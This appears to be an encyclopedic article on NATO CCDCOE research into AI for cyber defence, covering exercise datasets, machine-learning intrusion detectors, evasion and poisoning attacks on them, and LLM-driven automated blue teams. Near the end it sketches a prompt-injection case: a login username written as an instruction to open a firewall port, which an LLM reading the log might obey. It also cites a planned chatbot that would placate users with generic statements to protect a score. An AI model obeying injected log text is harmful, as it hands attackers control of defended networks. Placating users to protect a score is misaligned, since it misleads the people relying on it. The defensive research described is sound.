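# NATO CCDCOE research on artificial intelligence in cyber attack and defence

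## The centre and the kinds of research it publishes

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) is a research, training and exercise centre in Tallinn, Estonia. Its staff and guests study how states attack and defend computer networks, and which rules of international law apply when they do. Artificial intelligence has appeared in its publications since at least 2011, at first as a way to automate defence. According to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), AI in armed conflict had become a major focus of the centre's annual conference by 2026, with AI systems treated as both tools and targets of cyber operations.

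Estonia proposed the centre in 2004, soon after it joined NATO, and the alliance's transformation commander approved the idea in 2006. Estonia suffered cyber attacks in 2007. CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision* describes them as the first politically motivated cyber attacks against the country and as a wake-up call to other nations. Estonia, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Spain founded the centre on 14 May 2008, and NATO accredited it that October.

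NATO accredits centres of excellence such as the CCDCOE in Tallinn and draws on their work for doctrine, training and experiments, but they stand outside its command structure, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *What Is a NATO Centre of Excellence?* (2025). Member nations staff the Tallinn centre and pay for it. It had 39 member and partner nations in June 2026, by the count in the Belfer Center's *Securing Tomorrow* (2026). NATO allies join as sponsoring nations, each with one vote on a steering committee that approves the budget and the yearly programme of work. Like-minded countries outside the alliance, including Ukraine, can join as contributing participants. Governments therefore decide in broad terms what the centre works on, but their approval of the programme does not mean they endorse each author's conclusions.

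CCDCOE's research covers technology, strategy, operations and law. Its best-known publication is the *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of international lawyers set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. In 2025, the centre announced a policy brief on threats to ports, a handbook for cyber commanders, a study of the cybersecurity of weapon systems and an analysis of Russian cyber aggression.

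### Whose views the publications give

The centre's texts on AI come in three kinds, and they differ in how near they stand to the institution.

Papers by the centre's own staff are the most closely tied to it. *Automated/Autonomous Incident Response*, by Anastopoulos and Giovannelli, for example, examines how far software can take over the work of responding to an attack. It is not always clear who counts as staff, since the centre also publishes guests. Marta Stroppa was a doctoral candidate at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa and a visiting scholar in Tallinn, and she thanks the centre's lawyers for their help with *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, her study of whether states may lawfully let software respond to an attack by itself. The study carries the centre's standard notice near the front. Under this notice, the text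 is a product of the centre but does not necessarily reflect the policy or opinion of the centre or NATO, and the centre accepts no liability for harm from its use. A staff paper is therefore best read as one expert's judgement that the centre thought worth publishing.

Edited volumes of forecasts reflect the centre's own views less directly. The centre published two, in 2020 and 2022, and chose their subject, but outside specialists contributed chapters. The Stack, a technology news site, highlighted Franz-Stefan Gady's chapter in the 2022 volume. Gady, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, describes a future in which a battle management system links NATO's sensors to its weapons and sorts the incoming data with machine learning. The scenario is his own and is not evidence of what the centre expects.

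Of the centre's publications, the papers from CyCon, its yearly International Conference on Cyber Conflict, are the weakest guide to the centre's own views. The conference has met in Tallinn since 2009. Its 2026 proceedings hold 21 peer-reviewed papers in three tracks (legal, strategy and policy, technical), written mostly by people from outside the centre. Of the six people who wrote a 2025 paper on automating network defence, only Cosimo Melella listed the centre as his employer. The others worked for the Netherlands Defence Academy, Tallinn University of Technology and a Swiss defence research campus. But specialists have reviewed the papers, and for a reader who wants to know whether a method works, that matters more than where the writers are employed.

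### Locked Shields and Crossed Swords

Much of the technical work relies on two exercises that the centre runs every year. In the larger one, Locked Shields, national teams defend simulated networks against real-time attacks. It began in 2010 with four nations and 60 people. The 2026 edition drew more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, in 16 teams (Kovacs, 2026, *Locked Shields 2026*).

*Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Locked Shields exercise runs. Over two days, the defenders, or blue teams, play rapid-reaction units protecting a fictional country, Berylia. A red team playing the hostile state of Crimsonia attacks them. Each blue team defends more than 140 physical and virtual machines, including ordinary office systems, industrial controls and parts of a 5G network. According to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased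 Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025), the systems in the 2025 edition included power grids, satellite links and battle management systems, and the exercise also tested the teams on legal questions and disinformation.

The blue teams' work has four stages:

- **Hardening.** Before the attacks start, the team looks for weak points in its systems and closes them. The red team may have planted hidden back doors in advance.
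- **Monitoring and response.** The team watches traffic and logs, spots attacks and tries to stop them.
- **Reporting.** It documents the attacks it has seen.
- **Recovery.** It restores damaged systems, from backups or with the organisers' help.

Researchers also use these stages as a checklist, because each calls for different skills. A program that can sort through millions of connections to find a hostile one may be useless for writing a report that a commander can use, a language task that hardly any software could have attempted in 2011.

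Organisers mark the teams on how well they fend off attacks, on their reports, and on whether their services stay up. Pihelgas (2020), in *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises*, explains how the organisers measure the availability of each service and feed the result to a scoreboard that combines it with the other marks. The availability score keeps a team from winning by disconnecting everything. Defenders who block too much lose points, and so would automated software that disrupted its own side's services by acting on false alarms.

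The main attraction of Locked Shields for researchers is its recorded data. A company that records its own network traffic seldom knows which parts of it are hostile. The organisers of Locked Shields know which network addresses the red team used, so researchers can label each recorded exchange as attack or normal use. Dijk and colleagues did this with traffic from the rehearsal before the 2024 exercise and published the result for others to use. The recordings also show skilled people pursuing a goal against live opposition, whereas many laboratory datasets contain only scripted attacks.

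Dijk and colleagues acknowledge the limits of exercise data. Real attackers are subtler and use a wider range of strategies than a red team does in two days. The exercise also runs only once a year, so testing a new system repeatedly is slow. Smeets and Achberger, two researchers at ETH Zurich, object that exercises end and produce a winner, which cyber operations between states do not. A good result at Locked Shields is therefore decent evidence that a tool can cope with a fast, noisy assault, but much weaker evidence that it can cope with an intruder who gets in quietly and waits.

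Crossed Swords is the smaller exercise and trains attackers. In 2019 it had just over 100 participants, and its purpose was to prepare the specialists who make up the red teams at Locked Shields, as Cowan (2019) reported in *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise*. It has since broadened. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Centres of Excellence* (2023) describes an exercise that combines offensive cyber operations with "kinetic" ones, which use physical force. The 2025 edition brought together 240 people from around 40 nations to practise both defence and the full range of offensive operations, according to Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (2025). The exercise is also used to test new technology. In 2025 it hosted a test of a digital Red Cross emblem, which marks a computer as belonging to a protected medical unit, and in November 2026 the organisers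 brought in AI agents, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*.

### Rules, learning and agents

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors network traffic or logs and raises an alert when it detects signs of an attack. Traditionally, people build one by writing rules. Stroppa gives the general form: if X happens, do A, otherwise do B. A rule might trigger an alert whenever a machine inside the network contacts an address that a known criminal group uses. Such rules are fast, and a person can read them to see why an alert went off. But somebody has to write each one, usually after the attack has already been seen somewhere.

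Machine learning uses examples instead of written rules. Engineers collect many cases, such as records of network connections, and label each one hostile or harmless. A training procedure then adjusts numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels as often as possible. If the training has gone well, the program can also classify connections that were not in the training data. One common design is the neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the links between these units. The method is appealing because nobody has to write down what an attack looks like, but it also causes problems because the program depends instead on good labelled data, which is scarce. Dijk and colleagues also note that such systems perform poorly when conditions differ from those they were trained on.

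A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network trained on books, articles, websites and other text. It learns statistical relationships between words and uses them to produce new text. Since program code and system commands are also text, the same model can summarise a log, draft an incident report or write a change to a firewall's settings. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around an LLM, that pursues a goal through a series of actions, checking the result of each before choosing the next.

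The legal papers in particular also use the word "autonomous", which does not mean the same as "intelligent". Stroppa adopts a definition from earlier work at the centre, under which a cyber capability is autonomous if it can do its task without real-time interaction with a human operator. The capability does not have to learn, so a simple if-then program qualifies. Stuxnet, the worm that attackers used against the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009, also qualifies because its designers built it to work in networks cut off from the internet, where no operator could guide it.

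### Tyugu's case for AI in defence

The argument behind much of this research is older than LLMs. Enn Tyugu, a computer scientist at the centre and the Estonian Academy of Sciences, made it at the centre's third conference, in Tallinn in June 2011. In *Artificial intelligence in cyber defense*, Tyugu (2011) argues that events in a network happen too fast, and produce too much data, for people to handle without a great deal of automation. He adds that conventional software, with its decision logic fixed in advance, is hard to build against attacks that keep changing. Defenders therefore need flexible programs that can learn, and AI offers methods for making them.

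The first premise, speed and volume, is a reason to automate but not necessarily to use AI, since a firewall with fixed rules is already automatic and very fast. The case for AI in particular depends on the second premise, that attackers change their methods faster than anyone can rewrite the rules. The first premise also applies to attackers, who have too few people to search a large network for weak points by hand.

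Tyugu surveyed the existing literature to see which methods were ready for use. He found useful applications already in service, especially neural networks in perimeter defence, which guards the boundary between a network and the outside world. He listed intelligent decision support among the unsolved problems, since a program needs wide knowledge to advise a defender on how to respond to an attack. He was nonetheless convinced that many problems in cyber defence could be solved only with AI. The survey supports this conviction less well than it supports the finding that AI is already useful, because the success of neural networks at the perimeter does not rule out other methods for the remaining problems.

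In a short 2012 statement on his research, Tyugu warned that threats on the internet were developing faster than defences. He wrote that research was mainly reactive, with solutions following threats. Machine learning does not automatically solve this problem, because a detector trained on recorded attacks also depends on attacks that have already happened. It can detect new kinds of attack only if what it learned from old ones applies to them.

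Şeker (2019), writing from the centre eight years later, repeated Tyugu's argument in nearly the same terms in *Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques / Applications in Cyber Defense*. Anastopoulos and Giovannelli open their paper with a stronger version, that human-led response can no longer keep up with automated attacks, basing it on surveys rather than measured response times. They also report a dispute that Tyugu's summary of his case omits. One study they cite warns that AI could make clashes between states more aggressive, while another expects attackers to adopt it slowly because of its flaws, unless it gives them something they cannot get otherwise.

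## Machine learning for detecting intrusions, and attacks on the detectors

Experiments can show whether a detector trained on past attacks recognises later ones, and several research groups addressed this question at CyCon between 2018 and 2023. *On the effectiveness of machine and deep learning for cyber security* (Apruzzese, Colajanni and colleagues, 2018) examined how well machine learning serves defenders, including deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers. Four of its five authors presented *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning* (Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues, 2019) the following year. Citing the earlier paper, they cautioned that learning methods had open problems that anyone building them into a security system must deal with, and that retraining a detector as its network changes is difficult in itself. They called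 the use of machine learning in security "complex and still immature".

*Machine Learning-based Detection of C&C Channels* (Känzig, Meier and colleagues, 2019), presented at the same conference, describes a detector that seemed to work very well. It looks for command-and-control traffic, the messages between a compromised machine and the attacker controlling it. The five researchers all worked at ETH Zurich or armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office, rather than at the centre. They chose this traffic because its form depends on the attacker's software and hardly at all on the victim's network, so it should look much the same everywhere. Finding it also exposes a compromised machine before the attacker uses it.

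### How a traffic detector works

Känzig and colleagues used recordings of the Swiss blue team's traffic from Locked Shields 2017 and 2018. They kept only the first 96 bytes of each packet, enough for the addressing information but not the content. This shrank the data by about three quarters without reducing accuracy. Because the method doesn't need the content, it also works on encrypted traffic. Almost all web traffic is now encrypted, which leaves little that older systems can search for known malicious strings.

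Software then groups the packets into flows. Packets belong to the same flow if they share a source address, destination address, source port, destination port, and transport protocol. A flow begins with the packet that opens a connection and ends when one side closes the connection or after 15 seconds.

Next, a program turns each flow into a row of numbers, called features, such as the number of packets in each direction, their sizes and the gaps between them. The Swiss group began with 77 candidate features and cut them to 20 by repeatedly training a model and dropping the least useful one. They removed one at a time because when two features carry the same information, each can look unimportant while the other is present, and dropping both at once would lose useful information.

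The researchers also gave each row a label, using the red team's logs. They marked a flow as malicious if either end was a command-and-control server, since there was no innocent reason for any machine in the exercise to contact one, and marked all other flows as benign.

The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the largest packet exceeds a certain size. The forest did better than five other methods, including a neural network. Limiting each tree to ten successive tests and using 128 trees made the forest more robust. Once the features were ready, the trained forest classified a whole exercise's worth of new flows in less than a minute.

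### Precision, recall and false alarms

Researchers judge a detector mainly by two ratios. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP, the true positives, are malicious flows that the detector flags. FP, the false positives, are harmless flows that it flags by mistake. Recall is the share of the malicious flows that it catches:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

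False negatives (FN) are the malicious flows the detector misses. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision. Many papers therefore report the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which combines the two and approaches its maximum of 1 only when both are high.

The Swiss detector reached 99% precision and 98% recall when trained on data from the 2017 exercise and tested on data from 2018. With the years swapped, precision was again 99% but recall was 90%. Känzig and colleagues also ran the detector on half an hour of traffic from the start of the 2018 exercise, and it identified 10 of the red team's 12 servers. A blue team with that list could have started blocking those servers on the first morning.

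The 99% precision figure should be interpreted cautiously, because precision depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network carries 1,000,000 benign flows and 1,000 malicious ones an hour. A detector with 90% recall catches 900 of the malicious flows. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones, it raises 1,000 false alarms. Precision is then 900 / 1,900, or 47%, so more than half of the alerts analysts check are false.

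The same detector's precision rises to 99% when one flow in ten is malicious. The proportion was similar in the Locked Shields recordings, where command-and-control flows made up 13.7% of the 2017 data and 11.1% of the 2018 data. The published figures imply that the Swiss detector had a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, so the illustration roughly shows how it would have performed on a network with less malicious traffic.

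### Moving a detector to another network

Most studies of the time split a single dataset in two, so training on one year and testing on the next was a stricter test. But the red team used the same commercial tool, Cobalt Strike, in both years, and the recordings came from the same country's team. Gehri, Meier and colleagues (2023) widened the test in *Towards Generalizing Machine Learning Models to Detect Command and Control Attack Traffic*. They were also outsiders, and two of them had worked on the 2019 detector. They applied the same kind of random forest to five Locked Shields recordings, four from a "Country A" (2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021) and one from a "Country B" (2021). They trained one model on each of Country A's years and tested each model on all five recordings.

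The F1 scores from Gehri and colleagues were:

| Trained on | Tested on A 2017 | A 2018 | A 2019 | A 2021 | B 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 2017 | 0.993 | 0.966 | 0.007 | 0.856 | 0.215 |
| A 2018 | 0.945 | 0.993 | 0.060 | 0.806 | 0.167 |
| A 2019 | 0.743 | 0.928 | 0.791 | 0.351 | 0.000 |
| A 2021 | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.038 | 0.986 | 0.158 |

The 2017 and 2018 results confirm the earlier paper. Results for the other years are much worse, and no model came close to working on Country B's network, even the one trained on the same year's exercise. The 2019 data are unusual in having only about 4,000 malicious flows among 63 million. This gives a model few attacks to learn from, and such rare attacks also lower precision, for the reason illustrated above.

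Nearly all the features most useful to the models concerned packet size. Spot checks of the 2018 traffic suggested a reason. Infected machines checked in with the attackers' server every few seconds, and the server usually sent back a packet of exactly 277 bytes, probably its standard reply when it had no new orders. In 2019 there were two typical sizes, 223 and 277 bytes. In Country B's data, many malicious flows brought back no content, and the rest contained packets far larger than any in Country A's. The models had partly learned the habits of one red team using one set of settings.

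Känzig and colleagues argued in the 2019 paper that the red team could not escape detection by reconfiguring Cobalt Strike, because their detector's features did not depend on the options it offers. But Gehri and colleagues suspect that the two reply sizes in 2019 came from two different configuration profiles, which would mean that the settings do affect the features. They acknowledge that they base this on a handful of packets.

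Training on a mix of Country A's years and leaving out features that depend directly on timing both helped, to different degrees. Together they produced scores of about 0.99 for 2017, 2018 and 2021 and 0.64 for 2019, but the training mix included data from all four years. On Country B, which was not in the mix, the score was still only 0.185, with 11% recall.

Classifying whole machines worked much better than classifying single flows. The same model found about 33 of Country B's 39 infected machines and wrongly flagged 119 of 3,185 clean ones. An analyst can check a list of 152 machines, even if nearly four in five are clean. However, the method is better at finding intruders that generate a lot of malicious traffic. The model detected over 90% of machines that had contacted a malicious server more than a hundred times, but in the 2017 data it found only 19 of the 47 machines with at least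 one malicious flow.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. Dijk and colleagues cited this experiment in 2025 when they wrote that AI struggles outside its training data. Outside the exercise, Martin Ramos and Wang (2022) wrote in *A Machine Learning Based Approach to Detect Stealthy Cobalt Strike C&C Activities* that nobody had yet shown an intrusion detection system to be reliable against real-world use of Cobalt Strike. *Striking Back At Cobalt* (2025) reports that attackers can also shape the tool's traffic to resemble that of popular websites, and that security teams were still struggling to detect it. Machine learning is used despite these problems. In *The Role of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Apruzzese, Laskov and colleagues (2022) describe two industrial applications and the problems that affect real deployments.

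### Two public datasets from Locked Shields

The traffic recordings used for the 2019 detector were private, so other researchers could not check its results or train another detector on the same data. Companies rarely share recordings of real attacks, because the data reveal too much about their networks. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey that compares the available datasets on 13 properties, treats limitations in the data as a problem for the whole field.

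People at the centre helped to fill the gap with LSPR23, a dataset named after the Locked Shields partners' run, the rehearsal before the exercise. Dijk, Halisdemir, Melella and colleagues (2024), in *LSPR23*, describe about 16 million flows, of which they labelled about 1.6 million as malicious using a new and more accurate technique. At least two of the six, Emre Halisdemir and Mauno Pihelgas, were on the centre's staff in 2023. The six researchers repeated the Swiss group's experiment on the new data and got an F1 score of 0.997, against 0.984 in the original. This is good evidence that the 2019 result was not an accident of the private data, but it does little to show whether the detector would work elsewhere, since the new data come from another run of the same exercise and a tenth of the flows are again malicious.

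The successor, LSPR24, became public in March 2025. It covers 31.6 hours and contains 20 million flows between 13,000 network addresses, 372 of which belonged to the red team. According to *Locked Shields Partners Run 24 (LSPR24)* (2025), the dataset's public record, the simulated networks span government, military and energy systems. Dijk and colleagues also improved the labels for traffic inside the defended network, where an intruder uses one compromised machine to reach the next. The 2019 labelling rule would miss such traffic whenever neither end was a known attack server.

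LSPR24 also includes alerts from Suricata, a widely used rule-based intrusion detection system. Suricata raised many false alarms, some during hours when the red team was inactive. Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders need more sophisticated technology, but they did not test a learned detector on the same traffic, so the paper cannot show that one would have raised fewer false alarms. Other researchers can now make that comparison. Leoste's (2025) master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning and Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, uses data from the exercise to compare deep learning with other machine learning methods.

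### Evasion and poisoning

The red teams in these recordings were attacking computers, not trying to fool a machine-learning detector. Apruzzese and colleagues, all at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, studied attackers who do try to fool one. They classify these attacks by when they happen and what the attacker wants. Attacks made while the detector is learning are called poisoning, and the rest happen once it is in service. An attack on integrity gets malicious traffic classified as harmless, and is called evasion if the detector is already in service. An attack on availability makes the detector useless, for example by causing so many false alarms that the defenders switch it off.

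Research on image recognition often assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model and can do anything to it. The Modena group rejects this assumption for network security, sensibly arguing that an intruder who can rewrite the detector no longer needs to trick it. The group instead considers attackers with limited or no access to the detector.

For the evasion test, the researchers used a public collection of more than 20 million flows, including traffic from seven families of botnets (networks of infected machines under one attacker's control). They trained three types of classifier: a random forest, a neural network and a method that compares each flow with its nearest known neighbours. They assumed that the attacker already controls some machines inside the network and knows that a learned detector is in use and roughly what it was trained on, but cannot access the detector itself.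 Small changes to the duration and volume of the malicious flows reduced the detection rate to about a third of its former level for all three classifiers.

Känzig and colleagues had found their own detector much harder to fool. They replaced feature values in malicious flows with values taken at random from benign ones, starting with the most informative features. The model trained on 2017 data still performed well with ten of its 20 features disguised in this way. The one trained on 2018 data began to miss many attacks after five, although its alerts stayed reliable. The two papers do not contradict each other, because they used different data, features and disguises. Both groups altered numbers in a table of flows and did not send modified traffic across a network, so neither showed that malware could make all these changes and still work. More recently, Geiginger and Zseby (2024), in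 *Evading Botnet Detection*, built two detectors that performed well on botnet traffic and then evaded them by manipulating selected features.

Apruzzese and colleagues tried two defences against evasion. The first was to add disguised flows, correctly labelled, to the training data. This made the attack much less effective, but it protects only against the kinds of disguise that the defenders have thought of. The second was to remove the features that the attacker could manipulate. This stopped the attack completely, but the detector needed those features, and without them its performance on ordinary traffic fell well below what the researchers considered acceptable.

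Most of the other defences they review have a similar drawback, because they tend to raise the false-positive rate even when nobody is attacking. On the illustrative network above, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would cut precision from 47% to 31%. A defender who expects evasion to be rare may reasonably decide that the protection isn't worth the extra false positives.

Networks and attacks both change, so a detector gets worse over time unless its owners retrain it, and each retraining gives an attacker a chance to influence the result by poisoning the training data. In the Modena experiment, the attacker can write to the server that stores this data but has no direct access to the detector. He adds records that resemble his new malware and labels them benign. The classifiers had detected the new malware at respectable rates, but their detection of it dropped sharply after they were retrained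 on the poisoned data.

The group's own remedy is to store the training data in disguised form. For example, defenders might double every flow's duration and divide its byte count by ten before saving it, then reverse both steps when they retrain. If an attacker who does not know this inserts a false record with a duration of 2 and 240 bytes, the reversal changes it to a duration of 1 and 2,400 bytes, and it no longer resembles the attacker's malware. In the experiment this greatly reduced the damage. However, the protection works only while the transformation stays secret. The researchers assume that the attacker never suspects it, but someone who can read the whole server might notice that the stored flows look odd. Controlling who can write to the training data is a more basic defence, and the two can be used together.

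### Military AI as a target

Opponents might also want to fool AI systems other than traffic detectors. In a 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, writes that AI systems that advise commanders have new kinds of vulnerability, as do sensors, weapons and infrastructure that contain AI. Opponents can exploit these weaknesses through cyber operations, which may themselves use AI. Making advanced military systems resilient therefore becomes both more important and more complicated.

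Liivoja argues this without reporting any tests. The Modena experiments support his premise for one modest kind of system, but they cannot show how easily an opponent could mislead a targeting aid or a drone's sensors. He does identify a drawback that arguments for AI in defence tend to leave out, which is that every model a military installs is one more thing it has to protect. How much an attacker gains by fooling a model depends on what the model is allowed to do. A fooled traffic detector fails to issue an alert, whereas a language model that controls the firewall, a case Dijk and colleagues raise, could carry out the attacker's commands.

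## Automated response and language models in defence

After a detector raises an alert, security teams have to find out what happened, stop the attack and repair the damage. This work is called incident response. In their staff paper on the subject, Anastopoulos and Giovannelli argue that AI lets teams identify, investigate and remedy threats much faster and with less effort. They cite some commercial products that already automate the investigation of an alert, and others that act on their own to stop an attack in progress.

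Those two kinds of product carry different risks. A program that gathers the wrong evidence about an alert wastes an analyst's time, but one that disconnects a hospital's database by mistake causes an outage that an attacker might have wanted. Anastopoulos and Giovannelli stress that autonomy "is already a reality" in cyberspace, while the debate about autonomy in the physical world mostly concerns systems not yet in operation. Their claim is easy to accept under the definition that Stroppa adopts, which covers even a simple rule that blocks an address without human approval, but it doesn't settle how much judgement defenders should hand over. Anastopoulos and Giovannelli also note that organisations using AI in security report a better return on investment, although a tool that saves money can still block the wrong machines.

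### A blue team without people

In *Towards an AI-powered Player in Cyber Defence Exercises*, Meier, Lavrenovs and colleagues (2021) designed a blue team that needs no human help once the Locked Shields exercise has started. Artūrs Lavrenovs and Kimmo Heinäaro worked at the centre, and their three co-authors at ETH Zurich and armasuisse. To their knowledge, it was the first attempt at a fully automated team for defending a complex network. They left building it and comparing it with human teams to later work.

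The design has five parts: sensors, a situational awareness database, an AI engine, control logic and actuators. In an invented example, the red team uses an administrator's stolen password to log in to a server from an office workstation. Because the password is correct, a rule that detects failed logins would not trigger.

1. A sensor on the server forwards the log entry for the login, with the account name, the time and the workstation's address. Another sensor records the network connection.
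2. The situational awareness database stores both records with everything else the team knows, such as which machines exist, what they are for and which attack tools are in circulation. It links related records, so that one query can combine evidence from a machine's log with evidence from the network.
3. The AI engine compares the login with a model of normal behaviour, which it has learned from earlier data. This workstation has never contacted the server before. A few minutes earlier, it also connected to an unknown address outside the network. The engine links the two events and writes its conclusion, a probable intrusion, back into the database.
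4. The control logic reads this conclusion and picks a response. Blocking the workstation inconveniences one user. Resetting the server to its original state might remove whatever the intruder left there, but it would interrupt the service and cost the team points. The control logic decides to block the workstation and change the password.
5. The actuators carry out the decision. One adds a firewall rule, another sets the new password, and a third emails a report to the organisers.

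The AI engine passes its conclusions to the control logic and never acts on the network directly. The designers can set limits in the control logic, for instance by blocking the system from disconnecting certain servers.

Meier and colleagues devise an example in which the red team tricks a user into downloading and running a malicious file. The system records three events: the download, the start of an unknown program on the workstation, and a connection to a command-and-control server. The connection is detected by the same kind of random forest that Känzig and colleagues had trained on earlier exercises. Together, the three events trigger the system to stop the program, delete the file, prevent other machines from downloading or running it, block the server's address and write a report.

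Waiting for several signals also reduces false alarms, which matter more when software acts on them automatically. On the illustrative network in the previous section, a system that blocked every flagged flow would cut 1,000 legitimate connections an hour along with 900 malicious ones. If it also required a second signal that detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless flows, and the two signals' errors were independent, it would block 810 malicious flows and only ten harmless ones. Precision would rise from 47% to 99%. But the errors often coincide, because a legitimate software update, like an attack, involves a download, an unfamiliar program and a connection to a server that the workstation has not contacted before.

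Much of the design does not involve learning. Meier and colleagues put fixed rules at "Level 0", the bottom of their scale of AI, but warn against underestimating them because they catch known attacks with very little computing power. During hardening, the control logic applies secure settings that people prepared in advance. It also works out firewall rules from a list of the services each machine must provide, and blocks everything else.

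The organisers supply that list, the administrator passwords for every system, and the score. Meier and colleagues consider the score essential because it shows, almost in real time, which of the red team's attacks have succeeded. A company under attack has no equivalent. The design also relies on attacks being similar from one exercise to the next, so that the AI engine can learn to predict them. Meier and colleagues expect that others could easily adapt the framework to different networks, but it would not have these advantages there.

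Language was a weak point of automated defence in 2021. Exercise organisers employ simulated users, who open a support ticket when something stops working, and the blue team loses points if it doesn't solve the problem. Meier and colleagues planned to use a chatbot that would ask the user what was wrong and which machine was affected. If the chatbot could not interpret the answer, it might "try to please her with generic statements" to protect the team's score.

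### What language models add

OpenAI released ChatGPT eighteen months after that paper appeared. In 2025, Meier and his co-author Vincent Lenders returned to the design in a paper with Dijk and three others on what LLMs could do for it. They place LLMs mainly in the AI engine, but an LLM also widens what the system can read from its sensors and send to its actuators.

| Stage | Meier and colleagues' design (2021) | What LLMs could add, according to Dijk and colleagues (2025) |
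|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Applies prepared secure settings and compares files with known originals to find planted back doors | Finding flaws in program code and settings, and writing corrections |
| Monitoring and response | Classifies traffic, looks for unusual behaviour, and blocks or restarts machines | Interpreting logs, turning support tickets into tasks, and writing commands |
| Reporting | Fills in a prepared report form | Combining logs, timelines and intelligence about known attackers into a readable report |
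| Recovery | Reboots a machine, restores a saved copy or resets it | Working out which systems need recovery, writing restoration scripts and recording lessons |

Log analysis shows in detail what an LLM contributes. A log is a file in which a machine records events, usually one to a line. A server might write `Accepted password for charlie from 10.2.1.223 port 44286`, and later an almost identical line for a user called oscar at another address. To compare such lines, software first needs a template, which keeps the fixed part of the message and leaves blanks for whatever varies:

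`Accepted ___ for ___ from ___ port ___`

Once it has the template, the software can extract the account and address from every login and check them against earlier ones. In the stolen-password example, the AI engine would use this check to detect that the workstation had never logged in to the server before.

Older programs find templates by looking for patterns across many lines. The template above, from Dijk and colleagues, has a blank where both of their sample lines contain the word "password". A program comparing only those two lines would treat the word as fixed and fail to recognise a login with a cryptographic key as the same type of event. An LLM may have been trained on enough documentation for such servers to infer that the word can vary. This fits a result Dijk and colleagues cite, that some LLMs can infer a correct template even from insufficient log data.

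The usual method is to give the model instructions, a few solved examples and the new log lines, and then extract the template from its answer. Two of the reviewed systems, LILAC and DivLog, need an expert to prepare a larger set of solved examples first, while LUNAR and LLM-TD do not. LLM-TD, which Dijk's co-author Risto Vaarandi helped to develop, also runs on an organisation's own computers, so sensitive logs don't have to go to an outside company. LLMs need more computing power than the older programs and tend to be slower, but this matters less because the model only has to produce each template once. Ordinary software can then apply it to millions of lines.

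The evidence is less encouraging for network traffic. Dijk and colleagues cite work showing that transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs, can learn patterns in network packets and distinguish types of malware with little training data. RTIDS, another transformer-based detector, gave promising results when its developers trained it from scratch on network flows. But such training needs a lot of labelled traffic, so the data shortage that limited earlier detectors remains a problem.

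LLMs can also write commands. If the control logic finds an unauthorised program on an important server, the model can propose a script that stops it, isolates its files or changes the firewall, so nobody has to look up the syntax during an attack. If the system keeps a history of every change, it can also undo one that disrupts a legitimate service. Dijk and colleagues see particular promise in letting the model operate network devices or management consoles directly, checking its commands against policy and then running them with little or no supervision. This would weaken the separation in the 2021 design, where the AI engine had no direct access to the actuators.

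The evidence for these uses comes from separate studies, each of which tested one task on its own data. Dijk and colleagues review these studies and release a dataset, but they don't build or measure an LLM blue team. Good results on individual tasks do not guarantee a good team, because a mistake in reading a log can lead to a wrong command and then to an inaccurate report. The researchers therefore plan to integrate and evaluate single components first, starting with support tickets, reports, faulty settings and the combination of data from several sources.

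### Obstacles to removing the human

Dijk and colleagues list obstacles that become more serious as fewer people are involved in the process. Training or adapting an LLM for this work takes large amounts of good data, and exercises can supply only part of it. The model also needs effective instructions, which another program would have to write in a fully automated team.

The model is also limited by its context size, the amount of text it can process at once. The recordings behind LSPR24, the dataset from the 2024 rehearsal, include more than 6 million log entries and over 400 GB of network traffic. Other software therefore has to select the model's input. If this software discards the one log entry that reveals an intruder, even a highly capable LLM cannot find it. An LLM blue team would still depend on the quality of its simpler filters and detectors.

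LLMs also hallucinate, producing false statements that can be hard to tell from true ones. A model might, for example, wrongly identify a supplier's server as part of a known criminal network. An analyst who knows the supplier would probably notice the error, but a fully automated team might block the server and report a successful defence.

An attacker might cause such errors on purpose, because an LLM that controls the firewall has to read text that attackers can influence. For example, an attacker could try to log in with a user name that is an instruction to open a port in the firewall. The login would fail, but the server would copy the name into its log, and an LLM that later read the log might follow the instruction with an administrator's privileges.

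Checking the model's commands against fixed rules would help. A rule could stop the model from opening the firewall to an outside address, whatever it had read. Rules would be much harder to write for commands that are sometimes right and sometimes disastrous, such as shutting down a server.

Finally, researchers had no repeatable way to evaluate an automated blue team. The yearly exercise is too infrequent. The LSPR24 recording is useful for testing detectors and log analysis, but its attackers cannot react to a defender. If the automated team blocked their main server, the recording would continue unchanged. Dijk and colleagues propose a simulated network with automated attack scenarios, where researchers could run the same test many times and eventually set automated red and blue teams against each other.

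### From prototypes to teams of agents

In early 2025, Dijk and colleagues judged that AI was not yet advanced enough to fully replace human experts in cyber defence. Their reasons included false positives and the shortage of labelled data. They also cited the experiment by Gehri and colleagues, but it used random forests, so it is weak evidence about LLMs, which learn from far more varied material and can take new instructions without retraining.

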